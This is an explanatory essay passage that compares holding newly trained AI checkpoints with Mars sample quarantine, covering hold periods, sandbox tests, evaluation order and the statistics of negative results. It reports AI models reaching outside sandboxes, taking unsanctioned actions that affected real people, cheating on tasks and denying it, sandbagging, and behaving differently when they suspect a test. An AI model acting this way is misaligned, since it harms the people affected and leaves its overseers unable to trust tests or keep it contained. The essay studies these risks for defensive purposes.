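Tighter limits also take up staff time. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some environments were still out of use at the end of August. The company began much of this work in April, before it knew of the incidents, so the figures cover far more than the work of holding a single checkpoint. They still suggest that a developer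 cannot set up a serious hold in the few days before it wants one.

### What developers do now

Anthropic has set a length for part of the hold. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The wait is experimental, and is one of the voluntary steps that Anthropic's CEO describes alongside principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

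The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites the gap between that figure and the 14 days as a sign of the competitive pressure on Anthropic. Amodei has said the company may lengthen its wait over time.

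The rule is incomplete as a quarantine. It covers only capabilities research, so it does not stop staff from using the model for other work, such as writing software for products. It also starts only when training ends, by which time the model may have spent weeks acting in training environments.

The fixed 14-day hold resembles Apollo's 21-day quarantine, but an infected astronaut would probably have fallen ill within the 21 days, so staying healthy was evidence against infection. A checkpoint's weights do not change during the hold, so waiting reveals a hazard only if someone tests the checkpoint during that time. A better rule for finding hazards would keep the checkpoint on hold until specified tests were complete, with 14 days as a minimum.

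The 14-day wait would slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the leading developer kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about 2 weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice, but wants a longer one.

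Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz reports that it did so mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay also helps with containment, which such estimates leave out, by giving the company time to finish its barriers before the first checkpoint exists.

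A review before internal deployment partly fills the gap left by the 14-day rule. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review before the company opened an early version to wide internal use. The August risk report also has a section on the company's process for these reviews. A day is long enough to run a large set of automated tests in parallel, but it leaves people very little time to read the results, follow up on anything odd and argue about it.

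Amodei would go further and require companies by law to complete a risk assessment, including of security and monitoring, each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. That would place one check before any contact with the model and another before ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls for different safeguards at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that for research workloads OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits the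 damage from a breach, but network isolation is no less necessary, because somebody has to notice the problem before giving the order and an agent can take several actions in 35 seconds.

Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI tested the new barriers by having its strongest models attack them, and the models found weaknesses. NASA had ruled out the equivalent test, a rehearsal with a live germ.

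OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes a check during training: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards that standard. The proposal puts the decision at about the right point, because the model is gaining the ability to act and the company can still stop the run.

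Google DeepMind already conducted safety case reviews before public launches. Its September 2025 framework extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. This covers the danger a model can pose inside the company. But the review depends on somebody finding that the model has reached one of those levels, so it cannot be the default for a checkpoint that nobody has tested.

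### What a weakened sandbox can measure

Containment depends on the model as well as the barrier. Anthropic tested how often its models reached outside a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also describes Mythos 5.2 as less likely to escape in controlled tests.

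The sandbox is weak on purpose. In a very strong one, every model might score zero, and researchers could not tell a model that chose to stay inside from one that tried to escape and failed. When escape is easy, the score mostly reflects what the model is inclined to do. If the models faced the same scenarios, the thirteenfold drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is a real improvement in behaviour, too large to be explained by small differences in ability. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation because Mythos 5.2 is newer and better at finding software flaws.

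The test doesn't measure how well Anthropic's real barriers work. A model that leaves a weak sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios might escape a strong one far less often, or never. The figure also describes the model Anthropic was about to release. The hold is supposed to cover earlier checkpoints from the same run too, and those could have behaved quite differently.

Rates like these change with the setting. When AISI tested Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access deliberately on and the model's cyber safeguards off, it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 percent). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those actions affected real people and organisations. Neither 21 nor 39 percent is the model's overall rate, because the two tests offered different temptations and counted different things. A model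 may also behave better when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much difference this makes.

Even 3.1 percent is high if such scenarios come up often. If a model faced 100 of them, each with an independent 3.1 percent chance, it would have about a 96 percent chance of reaching outside at least once. Mythos 5.2 is much safer to work with than Mythos 5, but a developer still could not leave outside access open and rely on the model's good behaviour.

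### Five hundred checkpoints a year

ESA's limit of one in a million applies to a single Mars mission. An AI developer repeats the exposure with each new checkpoint, so the same limit gives much less protection. If each of n checkpoints has an independent chance p of escaping containment, then

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result for one year. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

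| Chance of escape per checkpoint | 20 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 percent | 39 percent |

If a barrier fails once in a thousand times, a developer with 500 checkpoints a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one escape within a year and about a 78 percent chance within three years. To keep the yearly risk at one in a million, the developer would need to reduce the chance of escape to 1 in 500 million for each checkpoint, which no developer could demonstrate by testing.

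The number of checkpoints being run is easier to change. A checkpoint cannot act unless someone runs it. If staff run only 20 of the 500, the chance that a model escapes by its own actions falls from 39 to 2 percent with the same barrier, though the other 480 can still be stolen.

The formula treats escapes as independent, which they rarely are when all the checkpoints share one set of barriers. Suppose every escape came from a single hidden flaw that released either all 500 checkpoints or none. The yearly chance of any escape would then be only 1 in 1,000, but the escape would be 500 times as large. Either way, an average of 0.5 checkpoints would escape per year. Real failures probably fall between these two extremes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all in evaluations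 built by the same partner.

Anthropic's search for those cases also shows how hard it is to estimate p. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. That gives a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from situations in which trouble was much less likely, not because the models were safer.

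A developer should therefore estimate the risk separately for each kind of use, and count runs as well as checkpoints. One checkpoint that spends a month in cyber evaluations may deserve more attention than hundreds that sit on a disk. Deleting the stored checkpoints would reduce the risk of theft, but it would also leave fewer to return to when training goes wrong, as Anthropic had to do in February.

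## Testing a sample for an unknown hazard

Scientists who open a Mars sample will not know what specific hazard to look for, whereas a laboratory testing drinking water for cholera can try to grow the bacterium, search for its DNA or check for its toxin. Scientists can expose Earth organisms to the Mars material and watch for harm, as NASA did with Moon rock, or they can examine the material for signs of life. In 2002 NASA planned to do both. Planners now rely mainly on looking for signs of life, and they use statistics to work out how much confidence a negative result justifies.

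### Exposing organisms and watching

*A Draft Test Protocol for Detecting Possible Biohazards in Martian Samples Returned to Earth* (Rummel, Race and colleagues, 2002) sets out the plan from a series of NASA workshops. Scientists would describe and sort the material, look for signs of life, and test the material on living things. They would do at least the basic tests on living things even if the samples contained no organic carbon.

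The first test would check whether the samples damaged the laboratory's containment materials. Staff would leave Martian dust in contact with small pieces of latex, epoxy and other such materials for weeks or months, then look for pits and pinholes. Next they would expose human skin, lung and gut cells, common microbes, and mice, including some without a working immune system, to the samples. Later rounds would add organisms such as rice plants, fruit flies, worms and bird eggs. If the early rounds showed no harm, the later ones could take place under lighter containment.

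The planners expected some cells to die simply because the dust was poisonous. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration*, note that the dust contains perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid gland's uptake of iodine. As in the Apollo tests, a poison did not count as a biohazard, so the planners needed a way to distinguish poisons from germs.

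Staff would take a little material from a cell culture exposed to the sample dust, add it to a fresh culture, and repeat this about twice a week for three months. If each transfer carries over a tenth of the material, only a millionth of a poison is left after six transfers and its effect fades, but a germ that multiplies between transfers keeps doing damage. Staff would also expose some cells to dust sterilised with gamma rays. If the sterilised dust did just as much harm, the cause would probably be chemical.

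This method requires no theory of what the germ is made of, but the germ has to grow in one of the chosen hosts, as in Apollo's tests. Rummel and colleagues conceded that many germs on Earth infect only a few species, and often only by one route, such as the lungs. Minerals in the dust could also confuse the results.

The tests would also have used 15 to 25 grams of sample, a small part of what planners then expected to have. But Perseverance's tubes hold only about 10 to 25 grams each (McDonnell, Teece and colleagues, 2026, *Mars sample return campaign*). The tests could use up a whole tube or more, and the result might not apply to tubes filled from other rocks. China's Tianwen-3 mission expects only several grams from its drill, too little for the tests.

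### Looking for life instead of harm

Some scientists had already emphasized finding life more. A 1997 report from the National Academies suggested that chemical methods might soon identify a single cell in an otherwise sterile sample. In 2002 the National Research Council called detecting life the central problem in certifying samples for release.

In 2012 NASA and ESA held a conference and workshop to update the 2002 plan. COSPAR, which helped coordinate them, reports that participants recommended opposite starting assumptions for science and safety. Scientists who hope to announce the discovery of life should assume the sample is lifeless until the evidence shows otherwise, while anyone deciding whether to release it from containment should assume it contains life until the evidence rules this out. An ambiguous measurement would therefore keep the sample in containment without justifying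 an announcement.

COSPAR's Sample Safety Assessment Framework, published in 2022, adopted this safety assumption and gave up trying to predict harm. Its working group concluded that nobody can reliably predict what a species will do in a new environment, even one from Earth. In 1935, for example, entomologists released cane toads in Australia to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They could study the toad beforehand, but it did little to control the beetles and poisoned native predators that tried to eat it.

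Under the framework, scientists therefore need to determine only whether they can exclude the presence of Martian life. If nothing in the sample is alive or able to multiply, they don't need to know which species it might have harmed. Even a harmless Martian microbe would keep the sample in containment. This drawback is reasonable, because scientists would have no quick way to show that the microbe was harmless.

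McDonnell and colleagues describe a protocol that builds on the framework. NASA and ESA set up their team, which worked from September 2023 to August 2024, and were still considering its proposal in May 2026. The team defines a biological hazard as a biologically active Martian agent "of organic origin" that could substantially harm any part of Earth's biosphere. This definition includes a microbe that causes no disease but crowds out a native species.

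### Why no set of tests can rule out life

McDonnell's team concluded that no practical test or series of tests could rule out the presence of Martian microbes. Every method depends on some assumption about the organism. To grow a microbe, staff have to supply suitable conditions, and most microbes in Earth's soil do not grow in the laboratory. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA until there is enough to read, works only on molecules very similar to Earth's DNA. A microscope can show cell-like shapes, but minerals can form them too.

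Using several methods helps if they miss different things. But a Martian organism could be rare, dormant and chemically unfamiliar all at once, and every method might then miss it. Even if scientists found Martian biological material, the team found no definitive way to tell whether it was alive and able to reproduce, and scientists might not know what would make it start reproducing.

The team therefore proposes to collect evidence in three steps until the probability of a hazard falls below a threshold the agencies consider acceptable, rather than try to prove that a sample is lifeless.

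### Mapping the variation in the tubes

A test of one small portion, or subsample, is informative about the rest of a tube only if the rest is similar. Scientists would therefore first map how the minerals and chemistry vary within and between tubes, then use statistics to decide how many subsamples to test.

Suppose a tube contains sandstone with a thin vein of salt that makes up 2 percent of its volume. If technicians take ten tiny subsamples at random, the chance that all ten miss the vein is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. If they know where the vein is, they can sample it directly. The 2002 plan suggested X-ray scans to find cracks, where any organisms would be most likely to live.

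Mapping saves material, but it relies on a judgement about where life would be. If Martian microbes lived mostly in the plain sandstone, concentrating on veins and cracks would make the microbes harder to find.

### Comparing the chemistry with a lifeless Mars

The second step is to check whether lifeless processes could have produced all the organic molecules in the sample. *The abiotic background as a central component of a Sample Safety Assessment* (Teece, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) makes this check the core of the assessment. Scientists compare the sample with an abiotic baseline, the mixture of chemicals they would expect if Mars had never had life, and look for anything that exceeds it.

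The comparison works because living things are selective. Lifeless chemistry tends to produce a wide variety of molecules, whereas Earth life makes large amounts of a few and joins them into chains. The Murchison meteorite, which fell in Australia in 1969, contains more than 70 different amino acids, but life on Earth builds nearly all its proteins from 20. Most amino acids also come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Lifeless reactions usually make about equal amounts of both, while proteins use the left-handed forms almost exclusively.

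Scientists can look for signs of life in a Mars sample by checking for a narrow, uneven selection of molecules that lifeless chemistry would be unlikely to produce. This works without assuming that Martian life uses the same 20 amino acids as life on Earth, or any amino acids at all. But scientists need to know how uneven the products of lifeless chemistry can be. Some meteorites contain a modest excess of left-handed amino acids, so a similar excess in a Mars sample would not be good evidence of life.

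A positive test result can be hard to interpret when scientists do not know the baseline, as happened with NASA's Viking landers in 1976. In one experiment, the landers added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrients. Soil heated to 160°C gave off almost none. Scientists had agreed in advance that this pattern would indicate life. But another instrument found no organic matter that they could attribute to Mars, and most concluded that reactive chemicals in the soil had produced the gas. Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, maintained until his death in 2021 that it had found life.

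Scientists now know much more about Martian soil, but Teece and colleagues still call for more research on the Martian background and on the smallest amounts that instruments can detect. Scientists will mistake lifeless Martian chemistry for life if they underestimate what it can do, and may dismiss real life as chemistry if they overestimate it.

### The carbon assumption

The baseline method assumes that Martian life is carbon-based and built from a distinctive set of molecules. An organism that was neither would leave nothing unusual in the sample's organic chemistry.

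The 2002 planners criticised the National Research Council for treating a sample without carbon as free of hazards while acknowledging that Martian life might be unlike any known life. Their own plan therefore did not exempt such samples from biohazard tests. They listed silicon, iron and aluminium as elements that unfamiliar life might rely on, but admitted that they could not say how likely such life was.

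The carbon assumption is probably sound. Carbon forms long, stable and varied molecules more readily than any other element, and it is common throughout the solar system. But life on Earth is the only example we have, so nobody can calculate the chance that the assumption is wrong. McDonnell's team accepted this uncertainty to get a method that uses little material and does not depend on choosing the right test animal or plant. Under its protocol, a sample could leave containment even if no one had exposed a living thing to it.

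One compromise would be to keep a few of the 2002 tests. Repeated transfers between cell cultures could reveal something that multiplies, whatever its chemistry. The chance of success would be small, since life without carbon probably couldn't make much use of human cells, but a trial would need only a few milligrams of dust.

### Ancient or recent, Martian or terrestrial

If the chemistry shows evidence of life, the sample goes into a "hold and review" while scientists carry out the third step. They try to determine whether the signal comes from ancient or recent life, and whether that life came from Mars or Earth.

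Dead organisms decay in recognisable ways. Proteins and DNA break into short pieces, and fats lose their more reactive parts until only plain chains of carbon and hydrogen remain. Intense radiation and reactive soil at the surface of Mars destroy proteins and DNA quickly by geological standards, so long, intact ones would suggest a recent origin. A sample with only degraded remains could count as non-hazardous. This might apply to the piece of Cheyava Falls that Perseverance collected.

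Decayed molecules in a sample are only limited evidence that nothing in it is alive. Scientists learned how decay works from rocks on Earth, and McDonnell and colleagues caution that some of the same changes may not occur on Mars. A rock full of ancient remains could also contain a few living cells, whose fresh molecules would be hard to pick out among so much old material.

Scientists can tell Martian life from Earth life by reading the order of the units in any long molecules and comparing it with databases of known organisms. The team rejected PCR for this because it could copy stray Earth DNA along with the sample's own. The team instead recommends reading the molecules directly, for example by drawing each one through a tiny pore and measuring how the electrical signal changes as the units pass. Direct reading might also work on molecules that differ somewhat from Earth's DNA.

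Direct reading needs more material, though. According to McDonnell's team, one such device can identify species from as little as 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. A typical bacterium has about 0.005 picograms, so 2 picograms is the DNA of about 400 cells. The team expects that instruments may have to work with rock containing only 0.5 picograms of DNA per gram, or about 100 cells. Collecting 2 picograms would then take at least 4 grams of rock, a large part of a tube, and probably more, because DNA sticks to minerals. The device could therefore miss a few dozen living cells, which might be enough to start a population on Earth.

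A match with a known Earth organism suggests contamination, but life on Mars and Earth could be related. Meteorites have carried Martian rock to Earth and might once have carried microbes too. If so, a Martian microbe could use the same kind of DNA as Earth life and have some recognisable genes. Scientists are probably more likely to mistake an Earth microbe for a Martian one, because databases include only a small fraction of Earth's microbes and an unlisted one from a spacecraft factory could look alien. The team advises treating a sequence without a match as potentially hazardous until scientists can show otherwise.

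The order of the steps creates another risk. Scientists start the third step only if the second finds evidence of life, so a sample with signs of life too faint for the second step to detect would never get the more detailed tests.

### How much five negative results are worth

Scientists can use Bayes' theorem to update a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose they think before testing that a sample has a 1 percent chance of containing a hazard. They run five independent tests, each of which detects a hazard half the time and never gives a false alarm, and all five are negative.

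Imagine 320,000 such samples. Of these, 3,200 contain a hazard and 316,800 do not. The first test misses half of the hazardous samples, which leaves 1,600 that still look safe. The second leaves 800, the third 400, the fourth 200 and the fifth 100. Among the 316,900 samples that have passed every test, 100 are hazardous, or about 0.03 percent. In general, if p is the probability before testing, d is the chance that each test detects a real hazard, and n is the number of negative tests, then

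chance of a hazard = p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Five mediocre tests have reduced the risk about thirtyfold, which is why the method appeals to people who can spare very little rock for testing. But only n is known. The other values are assumptions, and the table shows how the answer changes when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Chance of a hazard after five negatives |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.03 percent |
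| The probability before testing is 10 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Each test detects only one hazard in ten | 0.59 percent |
| All five tests detect or miss exactly the same hazards | 0.50 percent |
| There is a 20 percent chance that no test can detect the hazard | 0.23 percent |

The probability of a hazard before testing relies on guesswork more than any other number in the calculation. Scientists can point out that the surface of Mars is dry, cold and heavily irradiated, which makes living organisms unlikely, but they have no earlier samples from which to estimate the probability. Testing does not settle disagreements about it. Five negative results divide the odds of a hazard by 32 whatever the starting estimate, so two scientists whose estimates start a hundredfold apart will finish about a hundredfold apart.

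Scientists can partly measure the detection rate by hiding known microbes in Earth rock that resembles a Mars sample and seeing how often a laboratory finds them. COSPAR's 2022 framework called for such trials. These trials would show how well the tests find Earth life, which may be easier to detect than any Martian life.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests are independent, because several of them look for organic molecules and could all miss the same organism. In the last row of the table, even a thousand more negative results could not bring the probability below about 0.2 percent. Scientists would then do better to try a different kind of test than to repeat the same ones.

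McDonnell's team calls for a statistical threshold but gives no figure, and neither does the 2022 framework. If the agencies chose one in a million, the limit ESA uses for containment, the original example would need 14 negative tests instead of five. The team's statistical model, developed by Noel Cressie, was still unpublished in May 2026, so outsiders could not yet check its assumptions.

### Keeping Earth life out of the results

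Contamination from Earth is the main reason tests give false alarms. Mars samples probably contain less than 40 parts per million of organic carbon, or under 0.6 milligrams in a 15-gram core, so even slight contamination could be a large part of what the instruments detect.

This is why COSPAR wants outbound spacecraft to be clean even on sample-return missions. An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. For a mission that returns samples, the limit is 30, either for the whole lander or for the equipment that handles the samples. Engineers check this limit by measuring the spores before sterilisation and calculating how many should survive a treatment that kills at least 9,999 in every 10,000.

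The limits also leave out many microbes. COSPAR defines a "spore" as a microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows on a standard nutrient plate within three days. Microbes that fail either condition do not count, though their DNA could still turn up in a sample.

Since no spacecraft is perfectly clean, engineers also keep records of what it carries. They list every organic material with a total mass above one kilogram, and collect microbes and DNA from the rooms where they assemble the hardware. They also set out witness plates, clean surfaces that collect whatever settles during assembly. If a chemical or microbe from these records later appears in a Mars sample, scientists have good reason to suspect contamination. Perseverance carries five witness tubes for the same purpose. The rover repeats the sampling steps with these tubes but collects no rock, so anything organic inside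 probably came from the rover.

The records cannot cover every contaminant. For example, vapour from a lubricant can break down into an unlisted chemical and drift into a sample tube. Contamination can also begin after landing, so laboratory staff need to put blank samples through the same handling as the Martian ones.

Scientists can also be too quick to blame contamination. The Viking landers detected simple compounds of carbon and chlorine, which scientists attributed to cleaning solvents. After another lander found perchlorate in Martian soil in 2008, researchers proposed that perchlorate in Viking's heated soil samples had reacted with Martian organic matter to produce the same compounds. Viking may therefore have detected Martian organic matter that scientists dismissed as contamination from Earth.

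COSPAR warns that a false alarm could keep a sample locked up, and this problem is more serious when real hazards are rare. If contamination gave each of the five tests above an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless sample would have about a 23 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Only about 4 percent of the samples that raised an alarm would contain a real hazard. If cleaner hardware and better records cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent per test, that share would rise to about 66 percent, and reviewers would have much less reason to assume that contamination had caused an alarm.

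## Testing a newly trained checkpoint

Unlike a Mars rock, an AI model can react to being tested. It may infer the test's purpose from the input and then behave differently from how it would in deployment. But testers can run the same weights thousands of times without using them up, whereas scientists will have only a few grams of Martian rock for each test.

### The order of a first evaluation

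Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers dangerous abilities, breaches of the company's usage policy, cheating on tasks, safety when a model operates a computer, and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Based on these tests, Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2. The Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a similar range, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to work as an agent. Both cards group tests by subject, and this grouping doesn't show which tests staff ran first. The order matters for a checkpoint on hold because each result helps staff decide how carefully to run the next test.

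It makes sense to start with cheap automated screens. These are fixed sets of questions that the model answers without tools or a network connection and that software marks within hours. OpenAI uses static tests of this kind along with monitoring and automated auditing agents, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that its latest Gemini model had gone through "development" and "assurance" evaluations. Development evaluations help a model's own team improve it during training, while assurance evaluations inform release decisions. Screens suit the development stage, when the weights keep changing. If a checkpoint does badly on textbook biology, it probably can't guide someone through making a biological weapon, so staff can postpone the expensive tests on that subject. A good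 score on ethics questions is very weak evidence that the model will behave well, because it shows only that the model knows the expected answers.

Staff next test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, because a refusal could hide an ability that someone who stole the weights could still use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats each hazard separately. For cyberattacks, it starts with threat models, which describe who might do the harm and how, then assesses the model's abilities and reports on outside tests. If the model fails the tasks, staff can conclude that it couldn't do this kind of harm with the tools and effort used in the tests. They could then relax the limits that exist only because of that hazard. A success is easier to interpret. Both Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which shows that they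 had the skill.

The third group of tests covers behaviour, because a model with dangerous abilities may or may not use them unprompted. In 2026 AISI gave cyber tasks to five leading models and used an automated monitor to look for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. A setup error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model tried so persistently to cheat on it that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

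Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for putting it in the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A clean result in a behaviour test is evidence that bad behaviour is rare in similar situations, but it is much weaker evidence about different situations that nobody tested.

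Outside testers usually come last, because they need a fairly stable version of the model. They have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result, and their methods may catch hazards that the developer's own tests miss. Apollo Research, a company unrelated to the Moon programme, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against using that version even inside Anthropic. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version. If outside testers find nothing, their result supports the developer's conclusion, but only for what they had the time and access to check.

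They can also be a bottleneck. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could resume most of its evaluation work. A developer that needed one of the paused tests in September would have had to hold back its checkpoint or release it without AISI's test.

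### Weak ability or weak testing

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring the ability out. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with different limits on how many tokens (fragments of text) it could process per attempt. It completed about 10 steps on average with a limit of 10 million tokens, and about 16 with a limit of 100 million. If a developer had a rule to restrict any model that averaged 12 or more steps, it would have cleared Opus 4.6 after the first test and restricted it after the second. An attacker would have needed more money, but not more skill, to get the better result.

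Further training can also bring out hidden ability. In an exercise AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately (known as sandbagging), and another team tried ten methods of detecting them. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden ability, but training on a single correct example did. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

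That is a serious drawback for someone trying to catch a dishonest model, but it matters less for a decision about containment, because anyone who steals the weights can train them further. If one example is enough to turn a harmless score into a dangerous one, the developer should plan for the dangerous score, whatever caused the harmless one.

Nobody has to assume that models already sandbag of their own accord. AISI's December 2025 review found that models could underperform when told to, but no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). By October 2026, however, the chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon included a section on deliberate underperformance.

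Testers can never prove that they have brought out everything a checkpoint can do, because they could always try harder. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* states that the company was not highly confident that it had fully elicited the abilities a model would need for sabotage. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still lists as a limitation that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

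Testers could reasonably stop once they have matched the effort a real attacker could make. They would give the model the computing power, tools and extra training that a well-funded group could supply before the next evaluation, plus a margin for error. This would be too expensive for every saved checkpoint, but staff need to do it only for those they want to use, starting with the abilities that appear strongest in the automated screens.

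### When the model suspects a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably being tested. Unrealistic data or a tool that behaves inconsistently can reveal the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of one test's cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure.

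In the 96 percent of runs where the model considered that it might be in a test, it may have behaved as it would have anyway. But testers have very little evidence about how it behaves when the idea does not occur to it, because only 8 of 200 runs would be of that kind. Even if the model behaved well in all 8, its true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could plausibly be as high as 31 percent.

Models may also have suspected a test in some of those 8 runs without saying so, since they don't have to write down everything they work out. AISI gave models maths problems and stopped them from writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

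Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the model was told in one line at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

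Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a wrong one moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. A model might, for example, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push on when it should have stopped. This may also explain why peralice's line was so effective, since it told Fable 5.2 that its behaviour was what counted.

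A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good behaviour as evidence much more than it weakens bad behaviour as evidence. In the recreated AISI test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. A model that readily persuades itself that real people are simulated is dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

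A developer can check how much a model's suspicion of being tested matters by running each scenario twice, once unchanged and once with a line saying that it is a test and what the test is for. If the model behaves the same way both times, its suspicion matters less. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and it is probably a more realistic aim than building tests that no model can recognise. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, but a checkpoint on hold has no real use to compare with, so staff would have to rely on the gap they measured for its predecessor. That measurement could quickly go out of date, as the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 shows.

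### If one hazardous model in five always passes

If a Mars sample has a 1 percent chance of containing a hazard, passing five independent tests that each detect half of all hazards reduces that chance to 0.03 percent. In a hypothetical set of 320,000 AI models given five such tests, the same 1 percent, or 3,200, have a hidden tendency to sabotage their developer's work. One in five of those 3,200 recognises every test and behaves well throughout.

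These 640 models pass no matter how many tests staff run. Each test catches half of the other hazardous models that remain, so five tests reduce their number from 2,560 to 80. In total, 720 hazardous models pass, along with 316,800 harmless ones. A model that has passed all five tests has about a 0.23 percent chance of being hazardous, the same as a Mars sample that has passed five tests when there is a 20 percent chance that no test can detect the hazard.

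| Tests passed | Chance of a hazard if every hazard is detectable | Chance of a hazard if one hazardous model in five always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 5 | 0.03 percent | 0.23 percent |
| 10 | 0.001 percent | 0.20 percent |
| 20 | 0.000001 percent | 0.20 percent |

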